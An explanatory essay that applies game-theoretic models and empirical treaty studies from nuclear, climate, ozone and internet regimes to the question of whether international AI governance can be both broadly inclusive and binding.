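# Broad Membership or Binding Rules: Lessons for AI Governance from Nuclear, Climate and Internet Regimes

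## Inclusive and effective governance: the terms and the three regimes

States govern some technologies together because the effects cross borders and no single government can control them. They have done this for nuclear material since the 1950s and for greenhouse gases since the 1990s. On the internet, they share the work with engineers and companies. Political scientists call such an arrangement a regime, meaning the principles, rules, bodies and decision procedures by which states govern one issue. Regimes vary in how many states belong and how much the rules require of them, and negotiators have often found that increasing one reduces the other.

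Governments now face the same difficulty with artificial intelligence (AI). In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every member state. Joris de Mooij argues in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the inclusiveness that gives the forum its legitimacy also makes agreement on substance harder. The second meeting is due in New York in May 2027. Its chairs have to get governments to agree on "common understandings" in priority areas, according to the Center's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), but these would fall well short of binding rules.

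In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) describe a trade-off between wide participation and strict rules in all multilateral agreements, and predict that a single powerful AI institution would probably have to choose between them. How firm that trade-off is depends partly on what "inclusive" and "effective" mean, since people use both words in several different ways.

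### Breadth, depth, effectiveness and inclusiveness

Breadth is how many of the relevant states, or how much of the relevant activity, an agreement covers. An agreement can be broad by one measure and narrow by the other. Russia and the United States own close to nine tenths of the world's nuclear warheads, so a treaty between them can cover most warheads while leaving out about 190 other states. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned in November 2026 that the capacity to weaponise AI lies with two countries and a limited number of companies, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If he is right, an AI weapons agreement between those two countries could cover much of the activity but very few states. Conversely, a convention with a hundred members covers little of an activity if the states that carry it out don't join.

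Depth is how far an agreement requires its members to change what they would otherwise do. This measure comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, a response to scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes. Those scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaty commitments without much enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion, because states choose which treaties to make.

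They illustrate the point with a school-board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts the mistakes and is delighted to find few in either district. But the orchestras with less rehearsal time may have switched to easier pieces. Counting treaty violations has the same flaw unless one also knows how hard the treaty was to keep. If a treaty requires only what its members were already doing, they can comply perfectly without changing their behavior.

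Measuring depth therefore requires estimating what would have happened without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest using the state of affairs at signature or projecting the earlier trend forward, and they admit that either estimate is crude. They also model why depth is hard to sustain. Two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them equally. Each gains from the deal but would gain more for a while by cheating, which the other can punish by dropping the deal for some number of periods. A cut of 5 percent holds if the punishment lasts two periods. Larger cuts need longer punishments because the reward for cheating rises faster than the benefit of the deal. Even if the punishment never ends, the largest cut the two states can sustain is about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including an interest rate of 5 percent, but if the reasoning is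 right, deeper agreements need more enforcement in real treaties too.

Effectiveness is how much the agreement changes the outcome it was made to change, compared with having no agreement. It differs from depth, which concerns what the rules require of members. For example, ten states could agree to close all their factories that make a certain chemical, and do so, but the factories could then reopen in an eleventh state. The agreement would be deep and its members would comply fully, but it would achieve almost nothing.

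How effective a regime appears also depends on which outcome is measured. Cihon and colleagues recount that the 1987 ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol, encouraged replacing ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Judging the treaty by its effect on the ozone layer therefore gives a different result from judging it by its effect on the climate.

Inclusiveness means broad membership and a real say for members in making the rules. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that the seven rich industrial democracies of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred states were party to none. If those hundred states signed all seven, membership would be much broader but hardly more inclusive, because the new members would be accepting texts that others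 wrote. French President Emmanuel Macron has floated something close to this. dpa-AFX reports that 18 heads of state and government have signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and that Macron wants to make acceptance of its principles a condition for market access.

Governments left out of drafting rules tend to question the rules' purpose. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation worked on the negotiation of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. She told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, that some developing countries suspected "safety" was a way to keep AI from them. She said they had the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in mind as a precedent.

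### How a treaty comes to bind

A treaty takes effect in steps, and a state can stop at any of them. Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes the wording but binds nobody. States then sign it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the official keeper of several nuclear treaties, explains in its *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* that signing does not establish consent to be bound if the treaty also requires ratification. A state that signs declares that it is willing to continue the process, and in the meantime it must refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

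A state consents to a treaty by ratifying it, which many governments can do only after a vote at home. In the United States two thirds of the senators present must approve, so 34 of the 100 can always stop a treaty. A state that did not sign can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification, according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

Even after a state ratifies a treaty, it is not bound until the treaty enters into force and becomes legally binding, as DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, defines the term. Most treaties require a certain number or share of states to ratify first. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other states. The Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications, from states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption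 of the controlled chemicals. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate agreement, needed 55, including industrialised states responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions.

The Montreal and Kyoto thresholds for entry into force depend on the ratifying states' share of the regulated activity as well as their number. This protects early ratifiers from bearing the costs while the big emitters stay out, but it can delay entry into force. Cihon and colleagues cite Kyoto as an example of slow treaty-making: negotiations took three years, and the protocol, adopted in December 1997, entered into force only in February 2005. Even once in force, a treaty binds only the states that have consented to it.

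Under consensus, a text passes if no state formally objects. The 128 states that have ratified the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, make decisions this way. When they met in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries had proposed negotiations on weapons that can kill without human control. Campaigners noted that most countries supported work toward a new treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Løvold (2026), who is sympathetic to the campaigners, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused the word "negotiate". The conference settled on a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and gave itself two more years.

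There is still a case for consensus, because it keeps the states whose weapons matter most in the negotiations, and a treaty adopted over their objections would not bind them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the Geneva result a "significant achievement", while granting that the glass was half empty or half full. Consensus is also easy to reach when little is at stake. The General Assembly adopted the resolution creating the AI Dialogue by consensus, according to the United Nations, and that resolution committed governments to little more than meeting and talking.

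Most treaties let members withdraw. A party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave on three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A party to the Paris Agreement on climate may give notice once the agreement has been in force for it for three years, and its withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice. Negotiators therefore have to make staying more attractive than leaving for every state whose membership they need.

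### Nuclear, climate and internet, with ozone as a comparison

The nuclear regime deals with a dangerous material that few states hold. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, both hard to make, and one state that secretly diverts enough from its power stations or laboratories can threaten all the others. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and runs safeguards, the accounting and inspection of nuclear material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It recognises five states as having nuclear weapons, and every other member promises not to acquire them. Since the 1970s the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a smaller body of countries that export nuclear technology, has agreed common conditions for sales.

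Every state's emissions contribute to climate change. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted, and a state that cuts its emissions pays for the cuts itself but shares the benefit with states that do nothing. The main treaty is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments adopted in 1992 and which entered into force in 1994. Its members meet every year and have made two major agreements under it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set numerical targets for industrialised states, while the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each state set its own target. A separate scientific panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, has assessed the evidence for governments since 1988.

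The internet regime has no founding treaty, and its central task is to make systems work together. Networks can exchange data only if they use the same protocols, so a network that departs from them mostly cuts itself off. This is a coordination problem, in which each party wants to follow whatever rule the others follow, so the rule needs little enforcement. Engineers write many of the core standards in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which began in 1986 and lets anyone take part. ICANN, a non-profit corporation founded in California in 1998, coordinates domain names and numerical addresses. Governments have their own bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency. The UN's Internet Governance Forum, which first met in 2006, exists for discussion, and Cihon and colleagues point out that it has no mandate to negotiate agreements.

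They also list cybercrime, human rights and warfare among the internet matters that different venues handle. Scholars call a set of overlapping institutions with no single body in charge a regime complex. Governments often want different rules on these three matters, so the coordination logic that works for technical standards is much less helpful.

The ozone treaty is included as a comparison with climate because the two problems have nearly the same structure. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the layer of the upper atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light, wherever they are released. A country that kept using them would still have benefited from other countries' cuts. The legal form is also similar. Governments agreed on a general convention in Vienna in 1985 and a protocol with numerical limits in Montreal in 1987, which entered into force in 1989,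 much as they later followed the climate convention with the Kyoto Protocol. Since a 2016 amendment, the Montreal Protocol has also covered HFCs, which are greenhouse gases, so the two regimes now overlap.

Chesterman contrasts states' swift action on ozone with their difficulty acting on climate change despite fairly clear scientific agreement. Part of the reason may be the treaties, since the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-members and helps poorer members with their costs. Part may be economic, since a small number of companies made chlorofluorocarbons, whereas every economy uses fossil fuels. Because the treaties and the economics both differ, the comparison cannot cleanly separate their effects.

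## Why more members can mean weaker rules, and when they do not

The simplest argument that broader membership makes agreements shallower concerns voting. If a treaty's members together choose one rule that all must follow, each reluctant state that joins pulls the rule toward its own preference. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) built a model on this idea in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* and concluded that agreements that start small tend to end up deeper than those that start large. Later models produce different results because they rest on different assumptions about whether members need identical rules and whether a state that stays out still benefits.

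### One rule for everyone

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains the voting model with a simplified case, in which eleven states pump pollution into a shared body of water. State 1 wants to pollute least and state 11 most. Members vote on a single level for all of them, and the winner is whatever level the median member, the state in the middle of the line, prefers. A proposal to go lower loses because the median state and everyone above it vote against it, and a proposal to go higher loses for the opposite reason. With all eleven in the treaty, the median is state 6. If only the five keenest join, it is state 3. (Downs and colleagues required a two-thirds majority, but Gilligan says this doesn't affect the argument.)

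Suppose the eleven states would like to emit 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 110 units, 660 in total. The treaty of all eleven sets the level at 60 and the club of five sets it at 30, so the club's rule is twice as strict.

Gilligan points out that if members must all emit exactly the common level, the keenest states may emit more than they did before. With these numbers, the increases would cancel out the cuts, and the total would stay at 660 under either treaty. It makes more sense to treat the level as a ceiling. Under the wide treaty, states 7 to 11 then cut by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the total falls to 510. Under the club's ceiling of 30, only states 4 and 5 have to cut, by 10 and 20, and the total falls to 630. The club's ceiling is stricter, but it reduces emissions by a fifth as much as the wide treaty's.

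The wide treaty does better in this comparison only if the heavy emitters accept the ceiling. State 11 would have to cut from 110 to 60, and unlike a district that loses a vote in a national parliament, it can refuse to sign. Suppose no state will cut by more than 30. States 10 and 11 then stay out. The median of the remaining nine is state 5, so the ceiling drops to 50, and state 9 leaves because it would now have to cut by 40. If the ceiling for an even number of members is halfway between the two middle states, it drops to 45, and state 8 leaves because it would have to cut by 35. The treaty settles at seven members with a ceiling of 40, and total emissions across all eleven states are 600.

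The trade-off can also arise without voting. Gilligan describes a model by London, Slantchev and Stone in which one dominant state asks every member to contribute the same percentage of its national income. Small states won't pay as large a share as big ones, so the dominant state may leave some of them out to keep the percentage high. Both models require equal treatment of members, and Gilligan argues that this requirement creates the trade-off.

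### A separate limit for each state

Gilligan's model lets the treaty set a different pollution limit for each member. Two states that care about clean water can agree on low limits for themselves. If a third state cares much less, they can offer it a higher limit that is still below what it emits now. The first two have no reason to loosen their own limits, because the third state doesn't want them to pollute more.

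The formal version begins with what each state wants. State i has a preferred level for its own emissions, zᵢ, and would like everyone else to emit nothing. If xᵢ is what it actually emits, its payoff is

Uᵢ = −(xᵢ − zᵢ)² − Σxⱼ²

where the sum covers all the other states. With no treaty, each state emits its preferred level, and they would all be better off if each cut a little.

In the bargaining phase, a randomly chosen state proposes a treaty that lists the states it invites and a limit for each. If all the invited states accept, the treaty takes effect. If any refuses, there is no treaty that round, and a proposer is again chosen at random. The proposer gives each state just enough to make signing at least as good as waiting for the next proposal, and obeying at least as good as cheating.

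The enforcement phase then repeats indefinitely. If a member cheats, the others return to their preferred emissions for a fixed number of periods. This hurts them as well as the cheater, because they can't direct their pollution at one state.

Gilligan works through a case with five states. Four prefer to emit 1 unit and the fifth prefers 2. State 1 proposes the treaty. To see the effect of state 5's membership, he compares the treaty among all five with one in which the first four somehow commit to leaving state 5 out.

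| | State 1 | States 2, 3 and 4, each | State 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty without state 5 | 0.465 | 0.333 | 2 | 3.465 |
| Treaty with all five | 0.514 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.182 |

Including the most reluctant state lowers the total by more than a third, and part of the reduction comes from states 2, 3 and 4. When state 5 cuts its emissions, those three gain more than they need to sign. The proposer uses that surplus to ask them for deeper cuts. Each of those cuts also benefits the other members, which lets the proposer ask for a bit more. Gilligan proves that in this model adding a member never loosens any existing member's limit, except possibly the proposer's.

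The terms are uneven, though. State 5 cuts by about a third, while states 2, 3 and 4 cut by almost nine tenths, because pollution hurts them more when there is no treaty and they will accept a worse deal to end it. The proposer also has a large advantage. When all five states prefer 1 unit, the proposer ends up at 0.486 and the other four at 0.25.

Separate limits would also help the eleven invented states. If the five most eager states keep their ceiling of 30 and the other six each cut by 30, the total falls to 450, instead of 600 under the common ceiling, and still no state cuts by more than 30. Real treaties often work this way, and Gilligan cites the unequal emission levels under the Montreal and Kyoto protocols.

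Some agreements can't let members follow different rules, because a common rule is the purpose of the agreement. A monetary union has one money supply. The European Community's common external tariff forced some members to raise their duties on frozen chicken, and the United States retaliated in what became known as the Chicken War. Gilligan expects the trade-off between broad membership and strong rules to persist in such cases.

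His result also depends on the rule that a single refusal stops the treaty. State 5's payoff is −0.739 inside the treaty and −0.549 if the other four go ahead without it, so it would rather stay out. It signs only because refusing would leave everyone polluting until the next round. Gilligan calls this assumption a limitation, since real treaties usually enter into force before every relevant state has ratified. He also assumes that states know each other's preferences and care enough about the future for punishment to work. He does not claim that his bargaining procedure is typical.

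### Staying out and still benefiting

State 5 would prefer to free ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any. The economist Scott Barrett allows for this in his models. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between states, so a treaty lasts only if its members want to stay in it. He analysed such treaties in two ways and found both times that they do little when many countries share the resource.

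*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) uses a simpler model. Suppose a state loses 10 for each unit of restraint it exercises, and every state, including that one, gains 3. A state acting alone would have a net loss of 7, so it does nothing. Members of a treaty decide together and count the benefits to each other. With three members, the group would gain 9 and lose 10 for each unit, so they still do nothing. With four members, the group gains 12 for each unit, so all four restrain themselves. Each then gains 12 from the four units and loses 10, for a net gain of 2.

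None of the four will leave, because the remaining three would stop restraining themselves and the state that left would fall from 2 to 0. A fifth state, however, is already getting 12 for nothing. If it joined, it would get 15 and pay 10, so it would end up with 5. The same sums for larger groups show why they fall apart:

| Members | Net gain to each if all restrain | Payoff to one that leaves | What happens |
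|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 0 | The group does better by doing nothing |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | All four stay |
| 5 | 5 | 12 | A member gains 7 by leaving |
| 10 | 20 | 27 | A member gains 7 by leaving |
| 200 | 590 | 597 | A member gains 7 by leaving |

The treaty therefore has four members whether the world has ten states or two hundred. Its size is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit, here 10/3. In a world of two hundred states, each would get 590 if all of them joined. With only four members, each member gets 2 and each free rider gets 12.

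Larger treaties can survive, but mostly when their members gain little from them. In one of Barrett's examples, each state's restraint costs it 149 and gives every state 1. A group of 150 states will cooperate, because if one left, the others would no longer gain from restraint. Each member receives 150 and spends 149, for a net gain of 1. Barrett concludes that states cooperate least when they have the most to gain from it.

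A threat to abandon the treaty if anyone leaves would keep all two hundred states in it if they believed the threat, but they have reason to doubt it. If one state left, the other 199 would get 587 each by carrying on and nothing by carrying out the threat, and they could meet at any time and agree to carry on. Barrett therefore counts a threat as credible only if the states that have to carry it out wouldn't prefer to renegotiate. He applies this test to a repeated version of the game, and with these numbers full cooperation is again possible among no more than four states.

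The stable treaty has four members even though Barrett assumes that every state obeys the treaties it joins. This result bears on the Chayeses' dispute with Downs and colleagues over whether enforcement matters. Barrett thinks Downs and colleagues may be right that deep cooperation is rare, but wrong to blame weak enforcement. Under international custom, states must obey the treaties they have joined but are free not to join.

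The number four should not be taken literally, because Barrett's states are identical and have only two options, to restrain or not. In the models that *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes, members choose how much to do, and they do more when a state joins and less when one leaves, which gives states some reason to join. Allowing more than one treaty doesn't seem to help much, though. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that Barrett's result still holds with two agreements when there are many states.

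A weak treaty that attracts every state may do more good than a strict one that attracts only a few. In the example, four states doing one unit each provide 4 units of restraint, while two hundred states doing a tenth of a unit each would provide 20. Each of the two hundred would gain 59, provided they all stayed. Barrett (2002) shows that countries will often do better with a "broad but shallow" treaty than a "narrow but deep" one, though he has to relax his test of rational behavior somewhat to get full participation. So when free riding is possible, negotiators again face a trade-off between strict duties for a few states and light duties for many, even if no one insists on a common rule.

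### Benefits that members can withhold

The free riders in Barrett's example do well because nobody can stop them from enjoying the results. An excludable benefit is a gain from cooperation that members can withhold from non-members. Gilligan's test is whether a state can set its policy differently toward different countries. It can charge one country a higher tariff than another, or give visas to only some countries' citizens, but it can't emit one amount of a chemical toward its allies and another toward everybody else.

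When members can withhold a benefit, they can punish a cheater without punishing each other, and a state they invite has a clear reason to join. Negotiators may therefore attach such a benefit, usually trade, to a problem that doesn't have one. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring free riding on the Montreal Protocol, and the economist William Nordhaus's proposed climate club would use tariffs in a similar way.

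In the earlier example, a state that joins loses 7 on balance, since it gives up 10 and gets 3 back. Suppose members also give each other a trade advantage worth 1 to each member for every other member. With seven existing members, the next state to join breaks even. With eight, it gains, assuming the other states carry on as before, and each later state gains more. With only five, outsiders still prefer to stay out.

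The treaty therefore needs a critical mass, the smallest set of participants whose compliance would achieve most of the aim. In this example, it is also the point at which other states want to join. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a shared problem produces, "at best", a coordination game. The link can also be too weak to produce one. If each member's trade were worth only a hundredth of a unit, even two hundred members wouldn't offer enough to make up for the 7, and free riding would continue. Withholding trade usually also harms the states that withhold it, so outsiders may doubt the threat.

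The benefit can also be money. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes a club that rewards members with refunds for cutting emissions. It repeats a point from earlier work, that a deep treaty must give states reasons to join, remain and comply. A trade advantage given automatically to all members encourages states to join and remain, but it doesn't make them comply unless the other members are prepared to take it away.

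Benefits that can be withheld from non-members may do more to deepen an agreement than to broaden its membership. Harstad (2018), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, compares an ambitious agreement that attracts few states with an undemanding one that attracts many. He argues that the main advantage of linking trade to climate policy may be that members can set more ambitious terms without losing too many states, rather than that more states join. On this account, more ambitious terms still reduce membership, but by less.

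### Rules that states want to share

Coordination problems, such as the choice of internet protocols, need little enforcement because each state gains by choosing what others choose. Suppose eleven states are choosing between two technical standards, A and B, and each gains 1 for every other state that uses the same one. Seven have chosen A and four have chosen B. Even if a state using B values that standard at an extra 2, it gets only 5 in total, including 3 from the other B users. It would get 7 by switching to A, so it switches without any threat from the others. This makes A more attractive to the remaining three.

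Gilligan notes that when a policy has network effects, meaning that it becomes more useful as more states adopt it, the aim is to settle on a single one. States still have to follow one common rule, the condition that caused the problem in the voting model. They may argue hard over which standard to adopt, because those that lose must switch. But once they settle on one, a reluctant member gains nothing by leaving, so the others don't need to weaken the rule to keep it.

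Barrett thinks negotiators should look for coordination problems, or try to create them. In slides from 2016, he complained that climate negotiators kept relying on voluntary contributions, although the international system is "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination". He advised using the system for coordination. That is easier for a technical standard than for emissions, because a state that keeps burning coal doesn't lose anything when its neighbours stop.

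### Starting small and admitting members later

Downs and colleagues' advice to start small follows from the voting model. In the invented example, the club of five has a ceiling of 30. If it admits states 6 and 7 while they want to emit 60 and 70, state 4 becomes the median and the ceiling rises to 40. If it waits until both want 30 or less, the ceiling stays at 30 or falls. Gilligan suggests that the European Union's entry conditions for monetary union, which covered deficits and inflation, might have worked this way by keeping out states that would have wanted a looser common policy.

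But Gilligan also gives reasons to doubt that successful agreements usually grow this way. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), had 23 founding members, about 60 percent of the world's market economies. Nobody excluded protectionist states to keep the rules strict, and India, one of the most protectionist, joined in 1948. The European Union has become more integrated even as its membership has grown. Gilligan thinks this may be partly because members increasingly accept each other's rules instead of writing identical ones. These cases fit his argument that unequal duties ease the trade-off, but he warns that trade benefits can be withheld from non-members, a case he hasn't modelled.

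A regime that starts without this trade-off could also develop it later. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a working paper on GATT and the WTO, points out that a regime's ability to promote cooperation may decline as it gains members. It focuses on their practice of deciding by consensus, which lets every new member block deeper cooperation. Admitting states slowly would delay the decline but wouldn't prevent it.

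Free riding creates a different problem for agreements that start small. In Barrett's calculations, the fifth state has no more reason to join in ten years than it has today, so the club may stay small. Members could give it a reason to join by withholding something it wants until it does. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models members that cooperate only in part, and in that model a small coalition can grow large over time. Loose agreements in the model are broad and shallow and don't last as long as tight ones, but they leave countries better off overall. This supports starting small only if the early members don't ask too much of each other.

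The advice to start small is therefore most convincing where all members must follow the same rule or where members get benefits that outsiders don't. The table shows what the models predict for each type of problem.

| Type of problem | Example | Predicted trade-off between breadth and depth |
|---|---|---|
| Members must share one rule and want different ones | A single currency | Strong. Each reluctant member weakens the rule for all. |
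| Members can have separate limits, and no treaty starts unless all the invited states sign | A few states that share a polluted sea | None. An extra member can lead to deeper cuts by the others. |
| Restraint is costly, everyone benefits, and states can stay out | Cutting greenhouse gases | Strong. The treaty has a few members with strict duties or many with light ones. |
| As above, but members can withhold a valuable benefit | Pollution limits backed by trade measures | Weak once enough states have joined. Below that number, outsiders stay out. |
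| Each state wants to follow the rule that others follow | Internet protocols | Little or none. States argue over which rule to adopt. |

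## What studies of many treaties found

The formal models show when wider membership could weaken an agreement, but not how often it does. Political scientists have studied that by comparing large numbers of real treaties. Some have counted how many states join demanding treaties. Others have measured whether states behave differently after joining, which is much harder.

### Whether demanding treaties attract fewer members

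Downs and colleagues (1996) describe a plan to protect the Mediterranean whose negotiators reached consensus by removing every meaningful limit on dumping. Pollution then increased. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) cites this case to illustrate the usual view that states join shallow agreements and avoid deep ones, and tests that view on 211 environmental treaties and protocols.

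All 211 treaties were open to every country, and by 2006 each had between one and 180 ratifications. The researchers read each text and recorded whether it had certain features, such as numerical targets or a promise of aid. They estimated how the number of ratifications varied with each feature, allowing for the other features, the treaty's subject and the number of years it had been open. A result in the table is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it.

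| Feature of the treaty | Ratifications, compared with similar treaties without it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer | Yes |
| Monitoring provisions | 6% more | No |
| Enforcement provisions | 6% more | No |
| Dispute settlement | 29% more | Yes |
| Assistance for all members | 79% more | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more | Yes |
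| A secretariat of its own | 34% fewer | Yes |

Numerical targets seem to discourage states from ratifying, as the usual view predicts, but monitoring and enforcement don't. Assistance for developing countries more than offsets the effect of targets. A treaty with both would have about five times as many ratifications as a similar treaty with neither. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that governments don't necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more members.

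The figure for aid to developing countries probably overstates the effect of aid. The researchers acknowledge that negotiators are most likely to offer aid when a treaty needs both rich and poor members, so these treaties may have aimed for wide membership from the start. But the link between aid and ratification is strongest among the poorest countries, as one would expect if the aid itself attracted them.

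The result for enforcement is harder to interpret. Bernauer and colleagues say they can't rule out that most of the enforcement clauses are "little more than nominal", in which case states would have no reason to fear them. They recorded only whether a treaty had such a clause, because finer distinctions proved unreliable. Kyoto counts as having enforcement because of its Subsidiary Body for Implementation, and is coded the same as the Montreal Protocol, which has trade restrictions.

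The Montreal and Kyoto protocols have identical marks on every feature. The statistical model predicts 145 ratifications for Montreal and 64 for Kyoto, but that difference comes entirely from Montreal having been open about ten years longer. The actual numbers were 164 and 109. Because the method can't tell these two treaties apart, it can't show whether states avoid strong enforcement.

Another limitation is that Bernauer and colleagues could count ratifications only for treaties that governments had concluded. The hardest problems may never be negotiated, and negotiators may remove clauses that would have kept states away. The researchers therefore think they probably underestimate how much specific targets deter states, and perhaps how much monitoring and enforcement do. They argue, however, that if negotiators had removed everything objectionable, ratifications wouldn't vary so much from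 treaty to treaty. That is a good reason to think bargaining leaves some objections in place, but it doesn't show how many demanding clauses negotiators removed.

Their count also weights every state equally, so it measures breadth by the number of members, not by their share of the pollution.

### Whether treaties change what states do

For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched 24,096 records, found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects statistically, and combined the results of the 82 better ones. More than 250,000 treaties exist, and Mathieu Poirier, a co-author, told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?* that the analysis covered 53 of them.

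The studies measured outcomes as different as trade and child labour, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which gives the size of an estimate relative to its uncertainty. Z-statistics can show whether a group of treaties consistently worked as intended, but not how much difference they made.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team found no measurable effect overall for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. In their policy brief, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of these treaties may lack the rigorous studies that would show a benefit.

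For treaties outside trade and finance, the team looked at provisions for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. In the abstract, the team claims only that enforcement has "the potential to improve" these treaties, but in a short statement of the paper's significance they list treaties with enforcement as an exception to the general failure.

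This study and Bernauer and colleagues' may cover different clauses, so together they may not show that enforcement improves treaties without deterring members. States willing to join a treaty with an implementation committee might still refuse to join one that could fine or expel them.

Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement provisions, according to Poirier. One possible reason is that governments can deny trade to a country that cheats, whatever the treaty provides.

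The review also found that treaties negotiated among more countries tended to have weaker effects, which Poirier and Hoffman suggest may come from softening the text until everyone accepts it. The team had planned to compare small-group treaties with near-universal ones before it saw the results, in its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. But Poirier and Hoffman call the pattern only "suggestive", and it is hard to separate from subject matter. Treaties from economic bodies such as the WTO had measurable effects while those from UN agencies did not, and the WTO is itself a very large forum.

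Studies found the largest effects when they looked for a change at the time states signed a treaty. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the effects were much smaller at ratification and absent at entry into force. He and his colleagues think that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal duty does. Another possible explanation is that governments sign after they have already decided to change.

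### States choose which treaties to join

Comparing members with non-members can overstate a treaty's effect if many members had already complied before they ratified. Suppose 60 states ratify a ban on some practice and 40 don't. Ten years later, 45 of the 60 members (75 percent) and 10 of the 40 non-members (25 percent) have given up the practice. If 42 of those 45 members had given it up before they ratified, the treaty changed the behavior of at most three governments.

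Selection bias of this kind affects most research on treaties, because whatever leads a government to join may also lead it to comply. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), the political scientist Jana von Stein distinguishes treaties that constrain states from treaties that only screen them, which means they pick out states that would have complied anyway. To establish that a treaty constrains states, a researcher would have to show that members would have complied less had they not signed, or that non-members would have complied more had they signed, and nobody can observe either.

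Von Stein's test case was Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which governments give up restrictions on payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons had earlier concluded that the article held governments to that promise. Von Stein argued that governments that accept the article differ from the others in ways the data don't record. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed that this was a problem, but they put most weight on the first few years after a government lifts its last restriction, which they considered critical to what it does later.

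Comparing each state with its own past controls for permanent differences between states. However, a state usually ratifies a treaty once and never leaves, so there is only one change to study, and a new government or an economic crisis may have come at the same time.

Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. Hoffman and colleagues found that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, since they face few consequences for breaking them.

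Chilton and Tingley (2013), in *Why the Study of International Law Needs Experiments*, call for more experiments because existing data are a weak basis for causal conclusions about treaties. Researchers can't randomly assign treaties to governments, though, so experiments can test only parts of the question.

### Trade agreements as they gained members

Trade is easier to study because governments record how much each pair of countries trades every year, including the years before they shared a treaty. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge use about 680,000 such records from 1948 to 2012. They estimate how much more two countries trade when both belong to the GATT or the WTO, controlling for the pair's usual level of trade and each country's circumstances in each year. They then check whether that gain changes with the number of members.

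In 1948, when the GATT had ten members by the study's count, membership was associated with about 20 percent more trade between any two members. The gain shrank as more countries joined, and by around 1964, with about 60 members, it was too small to distinguish from zero. When the WTO started in 1995 with 98 members, the gain was nearly 50 percent, but it had faded in the same way by 2005, when the WTO had about 148 members.

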